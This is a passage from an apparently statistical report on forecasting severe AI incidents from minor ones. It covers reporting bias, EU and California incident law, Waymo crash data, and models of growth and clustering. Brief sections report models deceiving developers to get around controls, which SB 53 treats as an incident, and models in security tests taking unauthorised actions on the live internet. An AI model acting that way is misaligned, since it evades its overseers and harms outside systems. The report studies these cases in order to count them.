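If r₁ is the reporting probability for severe incidents and r₀ the one for minor incidents, the recorded share is

p × r₁ / (p × r₁ + (1 − p) × r₀)

Some forecasts are still fairly accurate despite this. A forecaster who takes both the incident rate λ and the escalation probability p from the record gets a λ that is 17 times too low and a p that is 15 times too high. The two errors nearly cancel, so the forecast rate of severe incidents is only 10% too low. The same forecast is exactly right for the rate of severe incidents that will enter the record.

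The errors no longer cancel when the forecaster combines one of these estimates with evidence from elsewhere. For example, if a developer whose own logs capture every incident records 30 a year and applies the 15.4% severe share from a public database, it will expect 4.6 severe incidents a year instead of 0.3.

The opposite mistake is to apply a sound estimate of p to an incomplete count. Suppose that 222 incidents happen in 24 months, two of them severe, and that the record contains both severe incidents but only 11 of the 220 minor ones. With a flat prior for λ and the Beta(2, 198) prior for p, the full count gives a forecast of 1.06 severe incidents a year, while the recorded count gives 0.13, about an eighth of that. With the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, both counts give 1.25 a year, because the number of minor incidents cancels out. Any forecast that depends on the number of minor incidents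 also depends on how many of them are missing from the record.

Trends in the total are just as unreliable. If the press becomes more interested in AI and the reporting probability for minor incidents rises from 5% to 10%, the record grows from 585 incidents to 1,080. A forecaster who assumes that p is constant would predict 85% more severe incidents, although only the coverage has changed. The record would still contain 90 severe incidents, and perfect reporting would raise that only to 100.

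This stability depends on 90% of severe incidents entering the record, which is plausible for fatal crashes but not for every severe harm. Mengesha and colleagues point out that news-based databases capture sudden, dramatic events reported in English more readily than slow and diffuse harms. If only 30% of severe incidents entered the record, the forecast would be 70% too low, and nobody could detect the error from the record alone.

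An analyst could undo the bias by dividing the recorded odds of severity by the ratio of the two reporting probabilities, here 90/5, or 18, but in practice that ratio is a guess. If it could be anywhere from 5 to 50, a recorded share of 15.4% is compatible with a true escalation probability of 0.4% to 3.5%.

### What the law counts as serious

Mandatory reporting should make incidents more likely to be reported, but current laws apply mainly to severe incidents. These laws could give forecasters better counts of severe incidents, but not of the minor ones needed for comparison.

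The EU AI Act counts an incident as serious if it leads to even one death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. California's SB 53 has a much higher threshold for its category of catastrophic harm, which requires death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. Its other categories include theft of a model's weights (the files that contain the trained model), but only if the theft leads to harm such as injury or death.

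SB 53 makes one exception, for a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. This can count as a critical safety incident before anyone is hurt, as Gomez and colleagues note. Under the EU definition, such deception generally would not be a serious incident unless it caused harm. California's incidents are therefore not a subset of the EU's, and a forecaster cannot treat the two laws as adjacent levels of one nested scale.

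The laws also cover different companies. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the EU's duties apply to high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models, while California's apply to a handful of leading developers. Neither law requires the authorities to publish individual reports.

Gomez and colleagues tested how well such criteria work by writing eight of their own and applying them to ten cases. They escalated five cases, issued a lower-level alert for two and discarded three. The criteria were fairly easy to apply to sudden, severe events with a clear link to AI, but difficult to apply when many small harms added up.

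OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, had risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Most of the conversations behind this estimate would look minor on their own, and the harm has no clear start or end. SB 53 refers to "a single incident" and has no rule for adding incidents together, whereas EU rules for the financial sector require banks to combine computer failures that share a root cause.

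Severity scales can similarly understate incidents that cause several kinds of harm. Gomez and colleagues rated the Grok deepfakes, taken together, at level 4 or 5. When they applied the scale's written criteria to each category of harm separately, the case scored 3 in several categories and no higher in any, so grading it by its highest rating would put it below "severe". The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* has a separate view for incidents rated moderate or high in several categories, and the number of these incidents almost doubled from 2023 to 2024.

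Gomez and colleagues suggest measuring how common a continuing harm is and reacting when it rises abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses. This seems better than counting such harms as incidents, because a figure like half a million affected users counts people rather than events. Gomez and colleagues wrote the criteria and judged the cases themselves, so their test can reveal gaps in the criteria but not how often real incidents fall into those gaps.

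### One event or four?

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four break-ins that happened during security tests. They are difficult to code under any of these rules, and the number of incidents depends on which rule is used. In all four, the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected.

| What counts as one incident | Number |
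|---|---|
| Everything with the same cause | 1 |
| Each burst of news coverage, as in the OECD monitor | probably 2 |
| Each case that Anthropic lists | 4 |
| Each test run | at least 7 |

Under the AI Incident Database's definition, editors could record either one entry or four, depending on whether they see one traceable episode or several events. Four entries with a note of the common cause are more useful for forecasting, because an analyst can merge entries later but can't easily split them. An analyst who treats the four as independent will overestimate the evidence they provide.

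The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a similar incident on August 4, saying that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) treats this case separately because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. That is sensible when investigating causes, but a forecaster estimating how often AI models enter outside systems without permission should count any case with that outcome, whatever the cause.

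The severity of the incidents is just as uncertain. If the damage went no further than unauthorised access, the actual harm was probably minor, but the potential harm was greater, as with the exposed database that Gomez and colleagues graded. Without deaths or major damage, the incidents would qualify under SB 53 only through its clause on deception, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. Under the EU definition, much would depend on whether entering the systems broke a law that protects fundamental rights. Anthropic has given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access to investigate, and METR's findings could change the grading.

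These choices can affect the forecast more than any of the mathematics. Suppose a forecaster has a 12-month record with no other severe incidents and uses a prior that adds half a severe incident to the count. Counting the four cases as minor gives a 29% chance of a severe incident in the next 12 months. Counting them as one severe incident gives 65%, and counting them as four independent severe incidents gives 96%.

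The count may also depend on how thoroughly people search, since Anthropic's first search missed the fourth case. The company has encouraged other AI developers to run similar reviews. If they do, the number of recorded incidents will probably rise even if models enter outside systems no more often than before.

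## Do driverless cars give the method enough data?

Driverless cars probably have the best incident records of any use of AI. The robotaxi company Waymo publishes how many miles its cars drive without a human driver, and a federal order requires every company with such cars to report their crashes. Crash outcomes also form nested categories: any crash, any injury, serious injury or worse, and death.

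### RAND's 275 million miles

A decade ago it seemed unlikely that anyone would collect enough miles. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, asked how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. Americans were then suffering 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet exactly that dangerous would get through one mile without a death with probability R = 1 − 0.0000000109, and through n miles with probability R^n. To have 95% confidence that a fleet is no more dangerous than this, n must be large enough to bring that probability down to 5%:

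R^n = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(R) ≈ 3.00 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A Bayesian forecaster with a flat prior for the death rate gets the same number. After 275 million miles without a death, there is a 95% posterior probability that the rate is below 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. They concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. By June 2026 Waymo had analysed 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas. It drove about 51 million of them between April and June, and at that pace 275 million miles would take about 16 months. But Waymo collected most of these miles after opening its service to the public, so their conclusion about testing before release still holds.

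In January 2025, a speeding vehicle in San Francisco hit a line of cars at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a passenger in another car, Shaban reported for NBC Bay Area. Nobody blamed the Waymo, but the crash belongs in the comparison because the human death rate also includes crashes in which one of the drivers did nothing wrong. One fatal crash raises the distance needed from 275 million miles to about 435 million, and two raise it to about 578 million.

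The mileage needed depends on the benchmark as well as the number of fatal crashes. RAND's figure covers all American roads, including freeways, which Waymo's comparison leaves out. In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) counted human drivers' crashes on non-freeway roads in four of Waymo's cities. Those drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. To show a lower rate, a fleet needs about 215 million miles if it has had one fatal crash and about 286 million if it has had two. Waymo has driven enough to pass with one fatal crash but falls slightly short with two. It does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes because, it says, it has too few miles for a statistically significant result.

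The other goals RAND considered take far more driving. Estimating a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20% takes about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. Showing that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, takes 11 billion miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objected that such calculations rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This hardly affects the 8.8 billion figure, which is based on 96 deaths, but it is a serious problem when the fleet is much safer than human drivers. For a fleet 80% safer, RAND's formula gives about 177 million miles, which is too low, because even a fleet with no deaths would need 275 million.

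### Crashes by severity

Waymo's safety page reports that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a reduction of 82.12%. Human drivers would therefore have had about 1,024 injury crashes (841/0.8212), and Waymo had about 183. For crashes with a serious injury or worse, the page reports 55 fewer, a reduction of 94.82%, which implies 58 for human drivers and 3 for Waymo.

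Waymo has an interest in these results, but Teoh and colleagues independently found much the same thing. Using the federal reports and about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, they calculated that Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. They counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

The table gives nested counts from both sources. The federal column covers all companies and includes cars with a human supervisor.

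| At least this severe | Federal reports, 2021–2024 | Waymo, driverless, through June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any crash | 736 | not used here |
| Any injury | 75 to 95 | about 183 |
| Serious injury | 6 | 3 |
| Death | 0 | not published |

The range in the federal column comes from 20 crashes whose severity the companies reported as unknown. Between 6% and 8% of the federal injury crashes were serious, compared with 1.6% of Waymo's. Part of the gap probably comes from different definitions. The federal column uses the companies' own severity grades, while Waymo counts a crash as serious on its safety page only if a police report also records an incapacitating injury or a death. When Waymo cannot get the police report in time, it marks the case as unknown, so the true number of serious crashes may be higher than three.

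"Any crash" is a poor choice for the model's lowest severity level. Until June 2025 companies had to report even trivial contact, and Teoh and colleagues judged 78% of the 736 crashes too minor for anyone to have called the police. The reporting order then set a minimum level of property damage, so the count would have fallen even if the cars had driven as before. Towing is also a poor sign of severity, because companies tow a car that cannot restart its automation, however light the damage. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined 2,450 crashes reported up to August 2026 and found 791 in which only the driverless car was towed, against 159 in which the other vehicle was. Counting crashes with a notable injury, an airbag deployment or any tow gives 1,052, but the total falls to 384 if tows count only when the other vehicle was towed.

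Airbag deployments are a clearer sign of a hard impact, and Waymo's cars had about 80 crashes in which an airbag deployed, where human drivers would have had 437. But such a crash may injure no one, and a crash that injures a cyclist may not set off an airbag, so this category is separate from the injury scale.

That leaves any injury as the lower level and serious injury or worse as the upper one. Waymo includes deaths in the upper level because, if a change to the cars turned serious injuries into deaths, a count of serious injuries alone would fall and the cars would look safer. This is a good argument for nested categories in general.

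### Forecasting the next serious crash

Waymo's data consist of n = 183 injury crashes, of which s = 3 were serious, over an exposure of 271.3 million miles. With a flat prior, the posterior mean for λ is 0.68 injury crashes per million miles, give or take 0.05. The forecast then depends mainly on the prior for p.

With a weak prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), the number of injury crashes again cancels out, and the chance of driving t million more miles without a serious crash is

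(1 + t/271.3)^−3.5

The alternative is to start from human crashes. In Waymo's human benchmark, 58 of 1,024 injury crashes are serious, or 5.7%. Human drivers have so many crashes that this ratio has little sampling error, but a forecaster still has to decide how far it applies to driverless cars. The table shows two possible priors. Beta(5.7, 94.3) gives the human ratio as much weight as 100 Waymo injury crashes, and Beta(57, 943) gives it as much weight as 1,000.

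| Prior for p | Estimate of p after the data | Median distance to next serious crash | Chance of one in the next 50 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1.9% | 59 million miles | 45% |
| Human ratio, worth 100 crashes | 3.1% | 35 million miles | 63% |
| Human ratio, worth 1,000 crashes | 5.1% | 20 million miles | 82% |

Fifty million miles is about three months of driving at the recent pace. A record of that length contains only three serious crashes, so the forecasts differ a great deal. Under the weak prior, the 90% range for the distance to the next serious crash runs from 4 million to 367 million miles.

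Waymo's record is already evidence against the heavier human prior. If 5.7% of its injury crashes were serious, the expected number of serious crashes would be about ten, and the chance of three or fewer would be about 0.7%. The true human ratio may be higher than 5.7%, because Waymo's benchmark adds an estimate of the injury crashes that drivers never report to the police but makes no such correction for serious ones. Without that correction, the human ratio would be about 8%.

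Waymo's more recent figures, through March 2026, provide a small test. They show 220.6 million miles and 47 fewer serious crashes than expected, a 94% reduction, which again implies three serious crashes. That means there were no new ones in the latest 50.7 million miles, unless a police report is still missing. A forecaster using the March data would have given this outcome a 48% chance with the weak prior and about 17% with the heavier human one (assuming injury crashes had been occurring at the same rate). The weak prior did better, but one quarter without a serious crash is not much evidence.

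### Why the human ratio may not apply

There are even fewer data on deaths. In the data from Teoh and colleagues, about 1.5% of human drivers' injury crashes were fatal, or about 1% after allowing for unreported injuries. At those rates, two or three of Waymo's 183 injury crashes would be fatal. Waymo's published total of three crashes with serious injuries or worse is consistent with that. Whether to use the human ratio therefore depends on how similar Waymo's crashes are to those of human drivers.

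Waymo's crashes tend to happen on slower roads than human drivers' crashes. Nearly half of Waymo's police-reportable crashes between 2021 and 2024 were on roads with limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. None were on roads with limits above 45, where human drivers had at least 20% of theirs. Speed affects severity. Among all the driverless and supervised cars in the federal reports, 14% of crashes were police-reportable when the automated car was stopped, 43% when it was moving at 11 to 44 miles an hour, and 55% at higher speeds, though the last figure is based on only 11 crashes.

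Waymo's crashes also differ in type from those of human drivers. Waymo had 2 single-vehicle crashes with injuries where human drivers would have had 72, and 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections where human drivers would have had 404. Its smallest improvement was in front-to-rear crashes, with 88 instead of 169. These make up 48% of its injury crashes, compared with 17% for human drivers.

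A change in the mix can lower p even if no type of crash becomes less dangerous. Suppose 1% of front-to-rear injury crashes and 6.6% of all other injury crashes are serious. Then p would be 5.7% with the human mix and 3.9% with Waymo's. With these invented but plausible figures, the difference in mix would explain nearly half the gap between the human ratio and Waymo's 1.6%.

Other drivers are at fault in many of Waymo's front-to-rear crashes. Jang found that in the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit them from behind. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes and concluded that very few were Waymo's fault. The clearest case of Waymo being at fault was a crash in which a wheel came off, which was a mechanical failure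 rather than a driving error.

This makes the human ratio more reasonable for some crashes than for others. When a speeding driver hits a stopped Waymo, the severity depends on that driver's speed and on who is in the vehicles, much as it would if a person had been driving the Waymo. A fatal crash in Dallas in August 2026 may be another example. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that the Waymo did not cause it. Human crashes are a much weaker guide when the automation itself makes an error, because its errors can differ from a person's. Software may misread a flooded street, for example, while a tired driver may drift off the road at night. Waymo's cars have caused too few crashes to show much about how severe such crashes tend to be.

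Driverless cars are also often empty, as they were in about half of the driverless crashes in Jang's data. Among the crashes that Jang compared, someone was hurt in 66% of those with human drivers and 28% of the driverless ones, but the driverless share rises to 44% if the car was occupied. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as its injury crashes, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. That is a fair defence of its claim to crash less often, but it doesn't help a forecaster estimate p, because an empty car removes possible victims from both minor and serious crashes, which could raise or lower the ratio.

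### New cities and freeways

Records from one place may also be a poor guide to another. In an earlier paper, *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, Jang (2026) fitted a hierarchical model to 648 Waymo crashes over an estimated 116 million miles. Reported crashes ranged from 2.9 per million miles in Phoenix to 10.2 in Austin. The model forecasts the crash rate in a new city by giving more weight to cities with similar streets, traffic and population.

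Before any driving in Miami, the model gave a median forecast of 0.68 crashes per million miles there, with a 95% range from 0.045 to 11.3. The median is lower than the rate in any of the four cities used to make the forecast, apparently because the forecast leaves out the large effect the model assigns to Waymo's main software version. Adding that effect back would make the median about six times as high. The wide range is harder to fix, because four cities provide little evidence about how much cities differ. Jang estimates that it would take about twelve cities to tell whether the measure of similarity improves the forecasts. In an established city, most of the uncertainty is about p, but in a new one λ may be just as uncertain.

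Freeways are a harder case because they are likely to change λ and p in opposite directions. They have no traffic lights and few pedestrians, so crashes should be less frequent per mile, but they happen at higher speeds. Waymo expanded its freeway driving in 2026, and in August it announced that it would soon start driverless tests on freeways in Dallas, the last step before offering freeway rides to passengers there. In November California barred its cars from freeways, and the company paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

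Suppose a fifth of Waymo's miles moved to freeways, where injury crashes were half as common per mile as on other roads but five times as likely to be serious. The overall rate of injury crashes would fall to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 90% of its old level. The rate of serious crashes would rise to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 5, or 130%. A forecaster who assumed a constant p would see injury crashes fall by 10% and predict 10% fewer serious ones.

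City records cannot correct this error, however many miles they cover. Waymo's comparison uses only surface streets, because it has too few freeway miles for a separate analysis, so its count would omit a serious freeway crash. The older federal reports contain very few fast crashes. Newer ones include more, such as a February 2026 collision in Scottsdale, Arizona, involving a Waymo travelling at 56 miles an hour, according to Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. But at the assumed rates, and with Waymo's recent mileage, freeways would produce only about 14 injury crashes a year, one of them serious. Even a rough estimate of p for freeways would take several years, and the software would have changed many times by then.

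Driverless car companies must report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The federal reports for 2021 to 2024 include 141 crashes involving Cruise and 53 involving Zoox, but an analyst cannot calculate either company's crash rate without the miles driven.

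## What if incidents become more frequent or arrive in clusters?

With mileage figures, forecasters can tell whether crashes increased because people drove more or because driving became more dangerous. Most uses of AI have no equivalent of mileage, so forecasters usually work with incidents per month. That number can rise because people use AI more, because each use has become more dangerous, or both. The forecasts so far have mostly assumed that it stays the same.

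### Counting by use instead of by month

A developer that knows its exposure can easily correct for growth. The formulas stay the same, but T and t are measured in tasks instead of months. Suppose the developer's AI system had 20 incidents in 1 million tasks in the first year and 40 incidents in 2 million tasks in the second. The rate was 20 incidents per million tasks in both years. If the developer plans to run 3 million tasks next year, it should expect about 60 incidents, and with the Beta(2, 198) prior the chance of a severe one is 47%. A forecaster who averaged over months would expect 30 incidents and put the chance at 28%.

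The number of future tasks is uncertain too. In *Forecasting aviation safety occurrences*, Flores, Rios Insua and colleagues forecast the number of flights with one model and the number of incidents per flight with another, then average over both. In national records from 2010 to 2018, dividing by flights was enough correction for only 25 of the 86 types of incident they studied. Another 56 had a trend, and four, including collision-avoidance warnings, became more common per flight when traffic was heavier, perhaps because of pressure on pilots and controllers. An AI company whose staff check an agent's actions could have the same problem if the number of actions grows faster than the number of staff.

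Their figures for wind shear, a sudden change of wind that is dangerous near the ground, also show that a rising rate can mislead. Recorded cases rose from 6 to 23 per 100,000 flights between 2010 and 2018. From 2010 to 2013, 13 of 686 cases were "major" or worse. At that ratio, 37 of the 1,950 cases from 2015 to 2018 would have been major or worse, but only 7 were. Most of the growth was in mild cases, possibly because pilots had become more willing to report them. A forecaster who assumed a constant p would have overestimated the number of major or worse cases by a factor of about five.

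For AI incidents, the best exposure figures are again for driverless cars. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* divided the AI Incident Database's monthly counts by the miles that companies reported driving autonomously in California. Between December 2020 and November 2024 there were 39 incidents over 23.4 million miles, or 1.67 per million miles. The raw counts were flat and the rate per mile fell, though the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). The paper interprets this as a sign that growth in driving, rather than greater danger, explains the number of incidents. The incidents came from several places but the miles came only from California, so expansion into other states would have inflated the rate.

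Deepfakes have no direct measure of exposure comparable to miles driven, so the study used the popularity of eight face-swapping programs on the software site GitHub, giving less weight to older popularity. The database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month between February and September 2025, the highest level in the series, but after adjustment for exposure and media attention, the risk was close to its historical average. The study does not settle whether the risk had returned to normal or the substitute measure of exposure had grown faster than the incidents.

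### Forecasting with a growing rate

A forecaster who has no exposure figures can let the incident rate itself grow. When the rate of a Poisson process changes over time, the expected number of incidents is the area under the rate curve, and this area replaces λt in the formula. If the rate starts at λ₀ and grows exponentially at g per year, then

expected incidents by t = λ₀ × (e^(gt) − 1)/g

P(no severe incident by t) = e^(−pλ₀(e^(gt) − 1)/g)

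A rate that doubles every year has g = ln 2, or about 0.693. If the rate starts at 30 incidents a year, the developer should expect 30/0.693, or about 43, incidents in the first year. If p is exactly 1%, the chance of at least one severe incident that year is 1 − e^(−0.433), or 35%. With no growth, the chance is 26%.

| Chance of a severe incident within | Steady rate | Rate doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
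| 1 year | 26% | 35% |
| 2 years | 45% | 73% |
| 3 years | 59% | 95% |
| Median waiting time | 28 months | 17 months |

Growth also changes the estimate of the current rate. If the rate has been doubling every year, 24 months of records contain only as many incidents as 13 months at today's rate, so 60 incidents imply a current rate of 55 a year instead of 30. The record would show 20 incidents in the first year and 40 in the second, and if the doubling continues, the forecast for the third is 80. With the Beta(2, 198) prior and the one severe incident on record, the chance of another within that third year is 56%, twice the steady-rate forecast.

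However, two years of counts give a poor estimate of growth. The increase from 20 to 40 is compatible with a yearly growth factor from about 1.2 to 3.4, which gives forecasts from about 39% to 72%.

Growth may also stop. In *Modeling Sparse and Bursty Vulnerability Sightings*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2025) fitted a Poisson model with a growth trend to public sightings of a newly discovered software flaw, such as discussions and published attack code. They held back the latest observations as a test, and the model's forecast for them was too high. They suggest a logistic curve, which rises and then levels off, while activity is growing, and exponential decay once it starts to fall. The test covered a single flaw over a short period, but the same error could easily occur with AI incidents. If the rate in the table kept doubling, the chance of five years without a severe incident would be less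 than one in 600,000, but that figure would be too low if growth stopped during those years.

### Discounting old incidents

Another approach is to give old incidents less weight, without assuming that the rate follows any particular curve. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque did this for core melts. At the start of each year, their model multiplies both parameters of the gamma distribution for the rate by a discount factor ω, between 0 and 1, and then adds the new year's accidents and reactor-years:

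a becomes ωa + new accidents

b becomes ωb + new exposure

Multiplying both parameters by the same number, ω, leaves the mean rate, a/b, unchanged but makes it less certain. If exposure is steady, the record never counts for more than 1/(1 − ω) years of data. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque estimated ω at 0.81 for core melts, which gives about five years, and at 0.68 for a broader set of nuclear accidents, which gives about three. In a later version of the study, *How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents* (2014), they found that the assumption of independence failed once they included less serious accidents, which is a problem for any method that relies on minor incidents.

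Discounting older years can make a forecast of rare events very unstable. With every year weighted equally, the Fukushima accident raised the estimated rate of core melts by 8%. With discounting, it raised the rate about 44-fold according to the working paper's results, although its abstract gives a tenfold increase. Two decades without a melt had lowered the discounted estimate to one melt every 22,600 reactor-years, and the accident then raised it to one every 510. The average over the whole record was one every 1,500.

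Discounting older records also makes the developer's forecast less certain. Suppose the developer's incidents arrived steadily and it discounts them by 10% for each month of age. Its 24 months of records then count as only 9.2 months, and a severe incident from 12 months ago counts as 0.28 of an incident. With the weak prior, which adds half a severe incident, the median wait for the next one falls only from 14 to 13 months. But the wait that the forecast gives a 5% chance of exceeding rises from 13 to 35 years. The chance of another severe incident within a year now also depends on when the last one happened. It is 71% if that was this month and 39% if it was 23 months ago.

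If only the incident rate is changing, the forecaster should give older minor incidents less weight when estimating λ but use the full record, equally weighted, to estimate p. Minor incidents are common enough that a few recent months are informative, but severe ones are so rare that discounting even one wastes evidence. Discounting only partly corrects for steady growth. If the rate doubles every year, the average over the 24 months is about 45% below the current rate, and discounting by 10% a month still leaves the estimate about 30% too low.

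### Sixty incidents from ten faults

One faulty model can serve millions of people, so a single fault can cause many incidents. If the developer's 60 incidents came from 10 independent faults that caused six incidents each, the uncertainty in the incident rate would be about 32%, the same as for a count of 10, instead of the 13% for 60 independent incidents.

Statisticians measure clustering by dividing the variance of the counts by their mean. The ratio is 1 for a Poisson process, and a higher ratio is called overdispersion. If each fault causes six incidents, the ratio is 6. Dividing the number of incidents by this ratio gives the number of independent incidents that would carry as much information. Rose and Sweeting similarly count Fukushima's three meltdowns as one event in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (2018), because the same tsunami caused all three. Counting them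 separately would raise the paper's total of core melts in power reactors from four to six.

Clustering is often modelled with the negative binomial distribution, which describes a Poisson count whose rate varies from month to month according to a gamma distribution. If the average is m incidents a month, and a smaller k means more clustering, then

variance = m + m²/k

P(no severe incident in a month) = (1 + pm/k)^(−k)

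With m = 2.5 and k = 0.5, the variance is six times the mean, as in the example of the ten faults. If p is 1% and each incident escalates independently, the chance of a severe incident within a year is 25.4%, compared with 25.9% for a Poisson process. Clustering hardly changes the forecast because two incidents from the same cluster are unlikely to both be severe.

Clustering matters much more for judging whether the rate has risen. The developer's new model caused 30 incidents in six months, twice the old rate. If the incidents were independent, the chance of a count that high without a real increase would be about 1 in 2,400. If each fault causes six incidents, the 30 incidents came from five faults where 2.5 were expected. The chance is then about 1 in 9, so the developer would have much weaker grounds for concluding that the new model was worse.

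The forecast can change a great deal if all the incidents from one fault are equally severe. If none of the 60 incidents had been severe, applying the Beta(2, 198) prior to incidents would give a 20% chance of a severe one in the next year. Applying the same prior to faults, with 10 so far and about five expected next year, would give only a 5% chance, but a severe fault would then cause about six severe incidents at once. The forecaster has to know whether the prior's severity rate of one in a hundred came from counting incidents or faults.

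Public data show only modest clustering. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, the variance of the monthly driverless-car counts was 1.2 times the mean, and for deepfakes the ratio was 1.85 after adjusting for exposure. An appendix gives ratios of 12 to 14, apparently because it counts by the date of news reports, and the 75 driverless-car incidents had 565 reports. The low ratios are only weak evidence that faults do not cause clusters, because the database's editors may already have combined related cases into one entry.

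### When one incident leads to another

Incidents can also cluster because one makes the next more likely. An agent that misreads the state of a database may go on to act on its mistake, and criminals may copy a successful scam. The standard model for this is the Hawkes process, which Ross and Markwick (2026), in *Bayesian Modelling of Nonstationary Extreme Values Using a Nonparametric Hawkes Process*, describe as a family tree. Some "parent" incidents occur at a background rate μ. Each incident, parent or child, then directly causes κ further incidents on average, with delays described by a function h:

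rate at time t = μ + the sum of κ × h(t − tᵢ) over all earlier incidents, where tᵢ is the time of incident i

If κ is below 1, each family dies out and has 1/(1 − κ) members on average, so the long-run rate is μ/(1 − κ).

Suppose the developer's long-run rate is still 2.5 incidents a month, but κ is 0.5 and direct follow-ups come after a week on average, with exponentially distributed delays. The background rate is then 1.25 a month, and each new incident raises the current rate by 2 a month, an effect that fades within weeks. With p at 1%, the forecast depends on what has just happened:

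| | After a long quiet period | After three incidents in quick succession |
|---|---|---|
| Current rate per month | 1.25 | 7.25 |
| Expected incidents, next month | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| Chance of a severe one, next month | 2% | 4% |
| Chance of a severe one, next year | 25% | 27% |

A burst of incidents doubles the risk for the next month but barely affects the risk for the year. Göttlich, Schillinger and Tosin (2024), in *Probabilistic modeling of car traffic accidents*, likewise consider the Hawkes process useful only for short-term patterns in road accidents, because its effects typically fade quickly. This changes if incidents in the same burst also tend to be similarly severe, a possibility that Ross and Markwick build into their model. They give the example of the American stock market, where large falls come in bursts and are larger in some bursts than in others. If AI incidents behaved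 the same way, one severe incident in a burst would be a reason to expect another.

There is some evidence that earlier errors help predict later ones within single sessions of AI agents. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, labelled errors in logs of coding agents, such as trying to read a file from the wrong location. They fitted one model that used earlier errors and one that did not, then tested both on 78 further sessions containing 52 errors. The model that used earlier errors predicted the timing better by 10 units of log-likelihood (90% interval 3 to 18), or roughly 20% higher likelihood per error. Earlier errors also helped to predict failures in a second dataset of 950 agent runs.

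The analysis was exploratory and used provisional error labels, and its result does not prove that one error causes the next. A hard task would produce several errors in one session even if none affected the others. The errors were also minor and occurred within single sessions, so they provide little evidence about whether incidents spread between companies or users. A forecaster would need public incident counts to study that, but *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* could not reliably fit a Hawkes process to the driverless-car and deepfake counts because they were too sparse.

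### Fixes and complacency

An incident can also make the next one less likely, because people respond to it. Uber suspended its driverless tests within nine days of its fatal crash in March 2018, which ended its exposure to further test crashes. More often, a company fixes the fault and keeps operating.

Engineers describe repeated repair with reliability-growth models, in which the failure rate falls as testing or use continues. A common version sets the total number of failures by time t to A × t^B, where B is below 1 if the system is improving. Suppose the developer had 40 incidents in the first year and 20 in the second. The total rose from 40 to 60 as the time doubled, so 2^B = 1.5 and B is 0.585. The total after three years should then be 40 × 3^0.585, or 76, with 16 incidents in the third year.

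The same 60 incidents, one of them severe, can therefore produce very different forecasts depending on their order. All three forecasts in the table use the Beta(2, 198) prior.

| First year | Second year | Expected in third year | Chance of a severe one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 16 | 17% |
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 28% |
| 20 | 40 | 80 | 56% |

Other reliability-growth models assume that a system starts with a limited number of faults and that engineers remove each one after it appears. The severe incident may then never happen. If the rate started at 30 incidents a year and halved every year, the developer could expect 43 more incidents in total. If p, the probability that an incident is severe, is 1%, the chance that at least one of them would be severe is 35%. This calculation assumes that every repair works and adds no new faults, which is optimistic for software.

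Real industries may learn slowly. Using a list of 99 events, Rose and Sweeting estimate that recorded incidents and accidents at nuclear reactors fell from 0.01 per reactor-year in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010, or about 2% a year. A second, much shorter list showed no clear improvement after the earliest years. The lists may also be uneven, since American reactors had about three and a half times as many recorded accidents per reactor-year as those elsewhere, and the researchers could not tell whether the American reactors were less safe or better documented.

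Repairs may also change p. According to *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2015), nuclear accidents have become less frequent but more severe. Engineers have more chances to fix common faults, so the faults that remain may be rare ones that do more damage. In that case, multiplying the falling λ by an old estimate of p would predict too few severe accidents.

Complacency has a similar effect. A company that has gone years without serious harm may cut back on human review or give its agents wider permissions. Relying on the escalation model makes this worse, because its forecast falls during quiet years, by more than a third over five years in the earlier example. If the company had meanwhile removed a check that used to stop half of the dangerous errors, the true rate would have doubled. The forecaster can guard against this by recording changes to safeguards and discounting the earlier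 evidence about p after each one.

### What a new model release does to the record

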